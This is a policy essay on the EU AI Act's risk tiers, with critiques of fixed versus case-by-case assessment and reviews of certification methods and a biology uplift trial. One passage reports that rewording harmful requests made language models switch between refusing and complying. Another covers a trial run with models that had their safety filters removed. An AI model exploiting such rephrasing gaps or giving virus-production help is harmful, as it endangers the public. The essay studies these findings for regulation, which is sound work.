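Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want public authorities to set the missing numbers. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. For each kind of AI system, an authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. They compare this to setting a speed limit, by which society accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

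The developer would then have to show that the system stays within the limit. For an image recognition system, it would take a sample of images, make many slightly altered versions of each, and record the system's highest confidence score for a wrong answer on each version. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The developer then averages these rates over the sample and adds a margin of error to get an upper bound. The system passes if this bound is below the authority's limit. The test doesn't require access to the inside of the model, and another laboratory can repeat it.

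Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system for cars. They divide the permitted failure rate among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise according to how often a car encounters each. This is a worked example, and they did not certify a real system.

The aviation limit is probably out of reach for this method. Levy and Perl calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²) samples for a margin t and a chance α of being wrong. They do not give the number of samples, though they point out that developers can work it out in advance. For a margin of 10^-9 and 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10^18 images. A computer checking a million images a second would take more than 70,000 years to get through them. For a limit of one failure in 1,000, the same formula requires 2.3 million images, which is practical.

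They also report that the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on small networks. If this means one percentage point, as their other figures suggest, the error could be ten million times the failure rate they want to certify.

Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed range, deliberate attacks or fairness. It would therefore miss discrimination, the main concern with a CV-ranking tool. Their proposal that an authority publicly set the acceptable failure rate seems more useful than their test. An authority could, for example, set the largest permitted gap between the rates at which a hiring tool selects equally qualified men and women, and let providers measure that gap with ordinary statistics.

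### Models with no fixed use

Such methods need a description of the inputs a system will receive. A braking camera receives images of roads and a CV tool receives CVs, so a tester can collect a representative sample of either. A general-purpose AI model may receive any text, and its provider does not know which products other firms will build on it.

Levy and Perl cite a finding from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that minor changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20%. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not indicate how a model will perform after release, and that lawmakers are wrong to treat them like crash tests for cars. This is convincing for general-purpose models but seems too strong for a narrow system whose provider can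 test it on the same kind of input it will receive in use.

General-purpose models also improve within months, so evidence about one model may be a poor guide to its successor and can be out of date before it is published.

### A trial that aged quickly

By 2025, language models were outperforming experts on written biology tests, which raised the worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Between June and August 2025, participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody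 taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety filters that normally block such requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly so in statistical terms. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

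This result makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using those models, but it does not prove that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. On the other hand, written tests can exaggerate the danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks were done entirely on a computer.

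Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that the trial's success rates would be 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold advantage from AI. This is roughly how people estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, using expert judgement anchored by one relevant experiment.

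The trial was soon outdated as a reference point. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. In November, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

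In one task, the original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The failures were therefore partly due to bad advice, which better models can fix, and not only to a lack of manual skill. This suggests a new trial could find a larger effect, but nobody can know how large without running one.

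According to the METR post, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on every model can be trusted in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Once a company has published a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can then download and run, it cannot take them back if the next trial reveals a danger.

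## The dispute over fixed tiers

Providers can know little about a system's harm before people use it, so it is fair to ask why legislators fix its tier in advance. EU law already takes another approach in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Mantelero points out, the GDPR makes each organisation judge the risk of its own processing of personal data, while the AI Act has a closed list of high-risk uses. Both laws are risk-based, but under the AI Act legislators judge whole kinds of use in advance instead of leaving each case to the organisation.

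### Deciding in advance

With a fixed list, a firm can learn its duties before it builds anything. A firm planning a tool that ranks job applicants can see that recruitment is on the list and include the cost of testing and documentation in its price. If its duties depended on the tool's actual risk, it would need a working product and data from real use to determine them, and even those might not be enough for rare harms.

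A list also saves supervisors work. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought heavy rules were holding industry back and wanted regulators to spend their limited time where it would do the most good.

Suppose a national authority has 8,000 AI systems to supervise and ten inspectors who together work 16,000 hours a year. If comparing a system with a list takes two hours, they can check every system in a year. If examining a firm's own risk assessment takes 40 hours, they can cover 400 systems, or 5%.

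Fixed tiers also leave firms less to argue about. An inspector can often tell from the sales material whether a product ranks job applicants, but judging whether it is likely to harm them requires a prediction, and the firm has most of the data. In 2023 Parliament wanted providers that considered a listed system harmless to notify the national authority, which would then have had three months to object. Mantelero expected this to be cumbersome and to leave room for litigation. The final Act lets the provider decide alone, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the system.

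The savings depend on how clearly legislators word the list. In appliedAI's sample of company systems, 40% had no clear classification under the draft law. If 40% of the 8,000 systems needed the 40-hour examination and the rest took two hours each, the authority would need about 138,000 hours. That is less than half of the 320,000 hours needed to examine every firm's risk assessment, but more than eight times the hours the authority has.

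### Judging each system separately

Gerlach, of the policy organisation Centre for Information Policy Leadership, argues for case-by-case assessment in *The case of the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft. In her view, rigid categories quickly go out of date, cover applications that turn out to pose no significant risk, and miss dangerous ones. She wants organisations to assess each use in its context, considering its benefits as well as its harms, and the risk of not using AI at all.

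Her evidence is a survey by appliedAI in which 33 to 50% of the startups that responded thought their technology might be high-risk, compared with the 5 to 15% of applications that the Commission had forecast. The startups were guessing about their own products under an unfinished law, so some of this gap probably reflects confusion about what the law covers. That confusion can still do harm, since a startup that wrongly believes it is high-risk may pay for lawyers or drop the product.

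The main weakness of Gerlach's proposal is that the firm assessing the risk has an interest in the result, which invites risk hacking. The Act has the same problem, because Article 9 leaves the provider of a high-risk system to identify and estimate the risks. But the Act usually requires the provider of a listed system to do the assessment, whereas under a purely case-by-case law the provider's own first estimate would also decide whether it had to look any further.

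### Ebers's objections

Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, accepts that risk should determine the rules but argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that much of the AI Act does not follow this principle. He says lawmakers should weigh benefits against harms, rely on evidence, regulate applications instead of techniques, keep burdens proportionate and correct the categories when they prove wrong.

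CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, commissioned the study, according to its announcement, *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). Ebers acknowledges the association's support. The European Journal of Risk Regulation accepted a shorter version. Ebers argues that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, but the announcement mentions "overregulation", legal uncertainty and cost, and not the areas he considers underregulated. Some of his points would lead to more regulation.

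Ebers complains that the Act does not properly account for benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. A neural network that finds tumours more accurately than a simpler program, but whose results cannot be explained, could be acceptable on that basis. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off. This is a real gap for medicine, where the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit. With a CV-ranking tool, however, the employer saves time while rejected applicants bear the errors, so a provider allowed to offset one against the other could too easily justify the harm to applicants.

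Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories. The Commission admitted in 2021 that solid data on harm from AI were scarce, and relied heavily on a public consultation that used closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk areas with little or no explanation. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. He is right about the process, but "arbitrary" goes too far. In most of the listed uses, an employer, school, lender or public authority decides something important about a person who cannot easily go elsewhere. Legislators can recognise that pattern without statistics, and waiting for data would have meant letting people be harmed first.

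His complaint about the closed list applies both to what it includes and to what it leaves out. Tools that find duplicate records or improve the wording of a text can count as high-risk because of the field they are used in, and the provider must then show that they qualify for an exemption. The Act does not cover military AI or systems that European firms build for hackers or dictators abroad, and it does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Some of these gaps have reasons, since national security remains the responsibility of the member states and the separate laws on cars and aircraft must take over the Act's requirements. A better example of a gap is healthcare software that does not legally count as a medical device. It can still affect patients' bodies and mental health, but the Act imposes almost no duties on it.

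Ebers thinks the definition of AI is also too broad, because it covers programs that follow rules written by people. These programs are more predictable than machine learning systems, yet the same duties apply to both in a listed field. Predictable programs are easier to test, but their decisions can still be unfair. For example, a hand-written rule could reject every applicant with a two-year career gap.

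The Act also overlaps with older laws. The GDPR and the AI Act both provide for human involvement and for explanations of decisions, but under different conditions. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, while the AI Act requires automatic logs of events throughout a system's life. Two authorities could investigate the same use of AI and, in the worst case, both impose fines. He objects to the separate class of systemic-risk models too, because the law does not tie it to any particular use.

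### Repairs without a new law

According to Ebers, this is "nothing that cannot be fixed", because the Act lets the Commission change the list in Annex III and the conditions for leaving the high-risk tier. Article 7 now makes benefits one factor among many. Ebers wants the Commission to treat them as a separate criterion and to publish its evidence and method for every change.

He proposes guidelines for predictable software that apply the requirements according to the technique used. The Act's wording allows this, because the rules on training data apply only to trained systems and human oversight must be in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy. Other guidelines could explain how the Act fits with data protection and product law and which authority takes the lead. He concedes that guidelines can only interpret the law, so legislators would have to revise some sector laws to remove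 real contradictions.

These tools are much better at correcting too much regulation than too little. The Commission can narrow an entry in Annex III or add an exemption, but it can add new uses only within the eight existing areas and cannot bring in anything the Act excludes. It can remove an entry only if the use no longer poses a significant risk, so a large benefit alone would not justify removal. His list also includes no remedy for his objection that a risk-based law is a poor way to protect fundamental rights.

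The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines leave no room for the individual assessment of exemptions that Ebers recommends. Legislators changed the law in 2026, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. Like Ebers, she considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. Her judgment of the changes is fair for the uses in Annex III, whose providers got later deadlines and a shorter registration form. It is less fair for machinery and safety components, where the changes altered who has duties under the Act.

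### Rights at every tier

Leufer and Hidvegi make a different, rights-based criticism in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the EU weakened its protection of human rights when it moved from the GDPR's rights-based approach to risk levels. Leufer works for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, where Hidvegi led the work on AI for several years.

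A private landlord might use AI to rank prospective tenants by how reliable they seem. Annex III covers credit checks but not private renting in general, so the tool is probably outside the high-risk tier, in which case its provider has no duty under the Act to test it for discrimination. But a tenant rejected because of her ethnic origin suffers the same wrong as a job applicant rejected for that reason. If the right not to suffer discrimination belongs to everyone, the critics can reasonably ask why a provider's duty to test for discrimination depends on whether Annex III lists the tool's use.

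Ebers agrees with part of this, although he approaches the dispute from industry's side. He argues that an interference with a fundamental right is either lawful or unlawful, and that nobody can place violations on a smooth scale from trivial to serious. Risk is also usually measured across a whole population, so a small average can hide a very large harm to a few people. He concludes that a product-safety law is the wrong instrument for protecting rights. Leufer and Hidvegi start from the same premise but want the law on AI to protect rights more strongly.

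Mantelero criticises the AI Act for having no general principles that apply to all AI. The GDPR has such principles for all processing of personal data, for example that an organisation may collect data only for a specified purpose and should keep no more than it needs. Parliament proposed some for AI in 2023, but the final text mentions them only in a recital. Mantelero also objects to the idea of acceptable risk. As he reads the GDPR, an organisation may not go ahead with processing that leaves a high risk to people's rights, whereas the AI Act lets a provider sell a system whose remaining risk is high if it counts as acceptable. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the GDPR requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority first and does not ban the processing outright.

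Defenders of the tiers reply that the AI Act adds to existing law, so a low tier takes away no right the tenant already had. The Act may impose almost no duties in connection with the landlord's tool, but the GDPR still covers the tenant's data, and EU equality law has prohibited ethnic discrimination in housing since long before the Act. If the landlord lets the software decide alone, the tenant can ask for human intervention and for information about the logic behind the decision.

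This reply is correct about the law, but it barely covers how the tenant would use those rights. She would first have to find out that software ranked her, then show that it treated her group worse, using data that only the landlord or the provider has. Equality law mostly works after the harm, while the high-risk duties require a provider to look for bias before anyone applies. Member states cannot easily fill the gap, because they may add their own restrictions on AI only where the Act permits it.

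A smaller set of duties for any system that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as telling those people about the system and keeping records they could use in court, would meet much of the criticism. Extending every high-risk duty to every system would cost more, and it would be a poor answer because it would impose the same paperwork on a spelling checker as on the landlord's tool.

### Whether "risk" is the right word

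In a supervised research paper, Fry questions the concept of risk, which Ebers wants to apply more consistently. The paper draws on Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, who distinguishes risks, which people can measure at least roughly, from uncertainties, which they cannot. Food inspectors can test a carcass for salmonella and know from long experience how often it makes people ill. Nobody has comparable experience of the newest general-purpose models. Fry argues that for some of them, both the harms and their probabilities are unknown, so the word "risk" suggests a control over the future that regulators do not have.

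The other half of Fry's argument is about power. Before anyone can calculate a risk, someone has to choose which outcomes are bad and whose losses count. A regulator that compares a loss of wildlife with an increase in poverty has no common measure, so it relies on its own values. The calculation then makes the choice look technical. Fry gives the example of food inspection, where France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain worked under the same EU rules but scored the risk of businesses very differently and reached different results.

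Fry thinks the harms that regulators overlook tend to fall on people with little influence. One example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returned pictures of black women. The Act would probably put such a search engine in the lowest tier, although it could affect how employers see people. Another example is speech recognition that works badly for some accents, so people have to change how they talk to use it. Fry describes the Act's tiers carelessly in places, for instance listing AI that controls access to education as banned when it is high-risk, but these mistakes do not affect the examples.

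The point about incalculable outcomes weakens case-by-case assessment more than it weakens fixed tiers. Legislators can list a use without estimating a probability, as they did in the AI Act. A firm that must decide whether its own system is high-risk needs some estimate, and if Fry is right, it cannot make an honest one. The objection about power applies to any law, including one that starts from rights, since judges and legislators also choose which interests to protect. A published list at least makes the choice visible, so people who disagree can campaign to change it. The list would be easier to challenge if legislators had explained why they chose each entry, but Ebers shows that they mostly did not.

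Fry suggests keeping risk-based rules but combining them with other means, such as pressure from civil society and trading partners. Regulators would also check regularly whether their approach works and change it when it does not.

### Rules by sector

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) proposes moving several listed uses out of the Act and into sector-specific laws. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

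The researchers held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, mostly video calls of 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants in October. They used purposive sampling, choosing people to cover different points of view rather than at random. Interviewees came from civil society groups and from companies in banking, healthcare, manufacturing, law and other fields, including SAP, BMW and the online bank N26. Two researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes. A study of this kind can show which problems people encounter and how they reason about them, but not how common the problems are. The association's networks may also have favoured firms with complaints.

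Most interviewees supported the Act's aims and its principle of setting duties by risk. SAP said it favoured this approach in all security regulation. Companies had trouble applying the tiers because they could not tell which one a product belonged to, and some doubted that anyone could determine a system's risk without knowing where a customer would use it. Some said they limited or avoided high-risk products. One proposal was to add categories between limited and high risk. Michael Kolain, of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital-rights group, objected that this would only add complexity and legal uncertainty.

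The interviews also give some support to the worry that firms will argue their way out of the rules. Hacker and colleagues report that organisations were already describing their products in ways that made them seem less exposed to the rules, and putting off a firm classification until the law became clearer. Civil society interviewees worried about the exemption for listed systems, and one thought its wording looked like a loophole. This is weaker evidence than a documented misclassification, but it suggests that firms try to avoid the stricter tiers, as one would expect.

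Companies were more specific about duplication. N26 estimated that Germany's risk-management rules for banks already cover about 90% of what the Act's conformity assessment requires. Tiplu, a medical software company, said that human oversight was the only really new element for its sector. These are the companies' own estimates. A requirement that a firm already meets should add little cost if authorities accept the same documents. The Act allows this for banks' quality management, but Hacker and colleagues find no clear equivalent for most of its other requirements.

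Their proposals draw on the interviews and, as they state, on their own professional judgement:

- **Employment** would leave Annex III and get its own directive. The treaty article behind most of the Act excludes rules on the rights and interests of employees, so some of its provisions for workers may lack a legal basis. A directive on social policy would also require the Commission to consult unions and employers.
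- **Credit scoring and insurance** would leave the list too, and legislators would add what is missing, mainly human oversight, to financial law.
- **Regulated products** such as medical devices and machinery would follow their own safety laws, which legislators would have to update for AI by August 2028. Any sector that missed the deadline would come back under the Act.

The deadline with an automatic return is the best part of the plan, because it gives a sector's lobbyists no reason to delay. But it applies only to products, and the employment proposal needs a similar safeguard. Member states have to write a directive into their own law, which usually takes years. If recruitment left Annex III before they had finished, CV-ranking tools would not be subject to high-risk duties in the meantime. Jürgen Bering, of the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, told the researchers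 that simplification is often a "cover for dismantling regulation".

Parliament tried something similar for products in 2026. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that Parliament wanted to exempt machinery, toys, connected devices and medical devices and have the Commission put AI requirements into the laws for those products. The dispute nearly wrecked the negotiations. The final deal made this change only for machinery, so the machinery rules the Commission must now write will be the first real test of the sector approach.

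### A vocabulary app in a listed field

A school might use an app that tests pupils on French vocabulary, predicts which words each pupil will forget and chooses the next day's exercises. The results don't count towards grades. The app still appears to be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that evaluates learning outcomes, even if only to steer learning. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk probably doesn't apply, because predicting a pupil's performance from that pupil's data looks like profiling.

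Fixed tiers give the wrong answer for a set of digital flashcards. The provider must prepare a conformity assessment, which may deter a small firm. Under Gerlach's approach, the firm would conclude within a day that the risk is minimal. But the maker of software that scores final exams could use much the same reasoning, by pointing out that a teacher can always check the marks.

Ebers's repair would work only if the Commission reworded the entry in Annex III, because its power to add exemption conditions does not extend to the rule on profiling. The new wording could limit the entry to evaluations that affect a pupil's grades, admission or progress. The vocabulary app would then leave the tier, the exam software would stay in it, and inspectors could easily tell which systems the entry covers. The sector proposals do not cover education, and the EU treaties do not allow the EU to harmonise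 national school laws. In answer to the rights-based critics, pupils keep their data protection rights whatever the tier.

### An image generator outside every list

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Caroli puts the number in the millions. At the time, neither the Act's bans nor the entries in Annex III clearly covered this. The Commission could not have added an entry that did, because image generation for the general public falls outside Annex III's eight areas. Article 82 lets authorities order corrections to a system that endangers people despite meeting all the requirements, but only if the system is high-risk.

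Other laws did apply, and Caroli mentions national criminal law, the EU directive on violence against women, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. This partly supports the reply to the rights-based critics. But Parliament and the member states evidently thought these laws were not enough, since they added a ban that requires providers to stop their systems from producing such images.

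The correction took most of a year. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June, with a start date of 2 December. This was quick by EU standards, because legislators were already considering an amending law. The Commission had proposed that law on 19 November 2025 to postpone deadlines and reduce burdens, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Without it, legislators would have had to start a new legislative procedure.

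Case-by-case assessment handles this example better than fixed tiers, which did not require the provider to consider foreseeable misuse. A provider that had to do so for any public image generator could hardly have overlooked sexual images of real people. It might still have played down the danger, but the authorities could have used its written assessment as evidence against it. Legislators could keep the list and add a brief assessment duty for systems that reach very large numbers of people, which would add no burden for the makers of school apps and tenant-ranking tools.

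## A proposal to grade situations instead of fields of use

Legislators could also keep the Act's risk levels and change what they apply to. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose giving a level to each situation in which people use a system, so that one product could be high-risk in one place and minimal-risk in another. They worked from drafts of the Act and published a shorter version of the proposal in 2023. The full article appeared in March 2024, the month in which Parliament voted for the final text.

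Under this method, an assessor describes the situation with a model from climate research, looks up a risk level in a table of likelihood and severity, and then uses a formula to check whether that level's restrictions are proportionate.

### Why the field of use can mislead

Novelli and colleagues describe risk in the Act as a ratio of hazard to safeguards. The more dangerous a system is, the more safeguards it needs before the risk becomes tolerable, and the tiers determine how many. They compare compliance costs to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. Such a tax works only if its size matches the harm, and they argue that tiers based on the field of use can set it too high or too low.

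The proposal's main example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Suppose that in one court the software relies on outdated records, its workings are secret and the judges don't understand statistics. In another court, the defence can inspect the data and have errors corrected. Both courts use the software for the same purpose, so a list of uses puts them in the same tier, although a defendant in the first court is in much more danger.

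They also object that the Act treats rights like technical standards that a product either meets or fails. Rights can conflict with one another and with the purpose of a system. For example, using more personal data may make a system more accurate but also intrude further on privacy. When legislators fix a tier, they settle these conflicts before anyone knows the circumstances.

### Four parts of a risk

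The climate model comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In that model, the risk of a flood depends on the storm (the hazard), the houses on the flood plain (the exposure), and conditions such as poverty or missing dykes that make the damage worse (the vulnerability). Climate researchers led by Simpson added a fourth part in 2021, the response, which means the measures already in place. Novelli and colleagues apply all four to the recidivism software:

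- The hazard includes opaque software, incomplete training data, and a test that does not measure what it is supposed to measure.
- The exposure covers defendants, and also principles such as equality, the right to a defence and the rule that people answer only for their own guilt.
- The vulnerability includes ethnicity, poverty and little education, as well as judges and lawyers who cannot interpret the software's output.
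- The response includes standards for data, checks for bias, human oversight, and rules against using postcodes, which can reveal ethnic or social background.

Each item on such a list is a "driver", and drivers can interact in three ways. They aggregate when they arise independently and each adds to the total, as with a coding mistake and careless supervision. They compound when the combination has an effect of its own, for example when unrepresentative data meets a model that fits its training data too closely. They cascade when one sets off others. For example, an opaque model may behave unpredictably, which makes it hard to manage and can threaten security and privacy.

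The two courts differ mainly in how the drivers worsen each other. Biased data does more damage in the court with secret software, because nobody can trace a wrong prediction to its cause. In the court with transparent software, a defence lawyer may notice the error and get it corrected.

The model also includes risks from outside the AI system. A tool for diagnosing skin cancer may misdiagnose some patients because of bias, while outdated liability law leaves it unclear who must compensate them. Together, these problems harm patients more than either would alone. "Ancillary" risks come from regulation itself. A ban on software that predicts recidivism removes any benefits the software had, may discourage innovation, and leaves courts to rely on judges' own estimates, which can also be biased.

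This inventory is probably the most useful part of the method, because an assessor can use it to decide what to examine and a provider can use it to decide what to change. According to Novelli and colleagues, likelihood depends on hazards and responses, while severity depends on hazards, exposure and vulnerability, but they give no rule for calculating either. Two assessors could therefore agree on every driver, yet one could put the likelihood of harm at 30% and the other at 50%.

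The outside risks also mix different people's interests. Novelli and colleagues include in a system's overall risk the danger that lawsuits will deter investment in AI. But a developer losing an investor is a different kind of harm from a defendant spending an extra year in prison, and the Act's definition of high-risk uses is about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

### From likelihood and severity to a level

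The assessor then looks up the level in a matrix with five degrees of severity and five ranges of likelihood:

| Severity of harm | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
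| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Suppose the recidivism software had a 70% likelihood of doing serious harm in the secretive court and a 30% likelihood in the open one. Its use would be unacceptable in the secretive court and high-risk in the open one. The open court might get the likelihood below 20% with better data, and the use there would then count as minimal-risk.

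The matrix also handles the school app for French vocabulary better than the Act does. If the app's worst possible harm is negligible, it is limited risk at most. Software that scores final exams could do at least moderate harm, so it would be high-risk if the likelihood of that harm exceeded 40%.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might fill in the cells differently, for instance by treating a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20–40% as high-risk. Whoever fills in the 25 cells makes the same kind of political choice as the legislators who wrote Annex III. The matrix also doesn't specify whether the percentages are per use or per year, and that choice alone can move a system from the first column to the last.

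### How much a safety rule may cost

The level from the matrix is provisional, because the burden of its restrictions may outweigh their benefits. To judge this, Novelli and colleagues use a principle from British safety law that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle divides risks into three ranges. Nobody may run an intolerable risk except in extraordinary circumstances. A broadly acceptable risk needs no special measures. In between, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure against it. Novelli and colleagues match the Act's bans to the intolerable range, high and limited risk to the middle range, and minimal risk to the acceptable range.

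On the usual interpretation of ALARP, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Suppose a factory could install a €300,000 valve that would prevent an expected €100,000 of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve, but ALARP may still require it, because a cost of three times the benefit may not count as grossly disproportionate. This tilt towards safety is reasonable because the estimate of harm may be too low, and because the workers who would be injured are not the people who would save the money.

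ALARP's status in EU law is unsettled. The rules on medical devices refer to it, but the Commission once took Britain to court over a similar phrase in its workplace safety law, arguing that it offered less protection than an EU directive required. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not clearly identified the legal standard that Britain had failed to meet. The Court did not decide whether the principle was compatible with the directive.

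### Alexy's weight formula

ALARP does not define "grossly disproportionate", and Novelli and colleagues doubt that money can measure fundamental rights. They therefore turn to Robert Alexy, a legal theorist known for his account of how courts balance constitutional principles. Alexy's proportionality test has three parts. A measure that harms one principle must actually promote another (suitability). No equally effective measure may do less harm (necessity). Finally, the greater the harm to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Novelli and colleagues express this last part in a simplified formula:

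W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here x is the value the AI system serves, such as public safety, and y is the value it endangers, such as privacy. I is how strongly a tier's restrictions interfere with x, C is how important it is to protect y in the specific situation, and Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. The result, W, is the weight of the interference with x relative to the need to protect y.

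The scale for all four inputs is 1, 2, 4 and 16. For I, a ban scores 16, the high-risk tier 4, limited risk 2 and minimal risk 1. For C, major importance scores 16, severe 4, moderate 2 and light 1. Novelli and colleagues accept a tier if W is between 1 and 4. Below 1 the tier is too soft, and above 4 it is too strict. A W of 4 means the burden of the restrictions scores four times as high as the need for protection, so the upper limit corresponds to "grossly disproportionate" in ALARP. Novelli and colleagues call this range reasonable but give no further argument for the upper limit of 4.

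ALARP compares a measure's cost with the risk it removes, whereas C in the formula stands for the importance of the endangered value and does not depend on how much the tier would help. Suppose a simple warning label, at the limited-risk tier, removed almost all of a severe danger. If the general weights are equal, W is 2/4, or 0.5, and the tier counts as too soft even though it works. The suitability test would not correct this, since it only excludes measures that do no good at all.

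### The recidivism calculation

In their worked example, Novelli and colleagues assume that the matrix puts a recidivism tool at unacceptable risk, which was also its place in the draft Act. The tool serves safety, with a general weight of 4, and endangers the principle of criminal culpability, also with a weight of 4. Protecting that principle in this situation scores 4, and the restrictions score 16:

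W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4

The result is at the upper limit of the range, so they conclude that the tier is appropriate. They add that the tier might need revision if the competing principle scored 2, since W would then be 8.

The article gives 16 as the score of the high-risk tier, but on its own scale a ban scores 16 and the high-risk tier scores 4. This is presumably a slip, because the example begins with an unacceptable risk. Using 4 for the high-risk tier instead gives (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, which is also within the range. A court could therefore use the formula to defend either a ban on the tool or its sale under the high-risk requirements.

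This is a common result. If the two general weights are equal, they cancel out and W depends only on I and C:

| Importance of protection (C) | Ban | High-risk | Limited | Minimal | Tiers within the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (16) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | Ban |
| Severe (4) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Ban, high-risk |
| Moderate (2) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | High-risk, limited |
| Light (1) | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | High-risk, limited, minimal |

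The scale allows 64 combinations of C and the two general weights. Exactly one tier falls within the range in 19 of them, two or three in 33, and none in 12. The necessity test could break a tie only if the milder tier protected people as well as the stricter one, and the parties usually disagree about that.

Two other sample calculations in the article use a score of 8, which is not on the scale. In one of them, (16 × 4) / (8 × 2) = 4, the conclusion depends on that score, which is the value of C. If C is 4 instead, W is 8 and the tier is too strict, but if C is 16, W is 2 and the tier is acceptable.

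Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights in advance, but say that assessors could compare the inputs without numbers. The formula still helps by making people state what they are weighing against what, but it rarely settles which tier is right. The final Act divides recidivism tools by how they work. The ban covers only predictions from a profile alone, while Annex III lists tools that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis.

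### Catastrophic harm

In the matrix, the most severe harms count as only limited risk if their likelihood is at most 20%. A system with a 10% chance of causing an epidemic that killed a million people would therefore be in the same tier as an ordinary chatbot, while a system with a 70% chance of causing light harm would be in the high-risk tier.

The first column is too wide for catastrophic risks. It treats a 19% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance alike, although aviation authorities would ground an aircraft over a far smaller difference. Nearly every catastrophe worth regulating belongs in that column, since few people would launch a system they thought more than 20% likely to cause one. The severity scale is also imprecise because its five labels have no definitions, so "major" could mean one death or a million.

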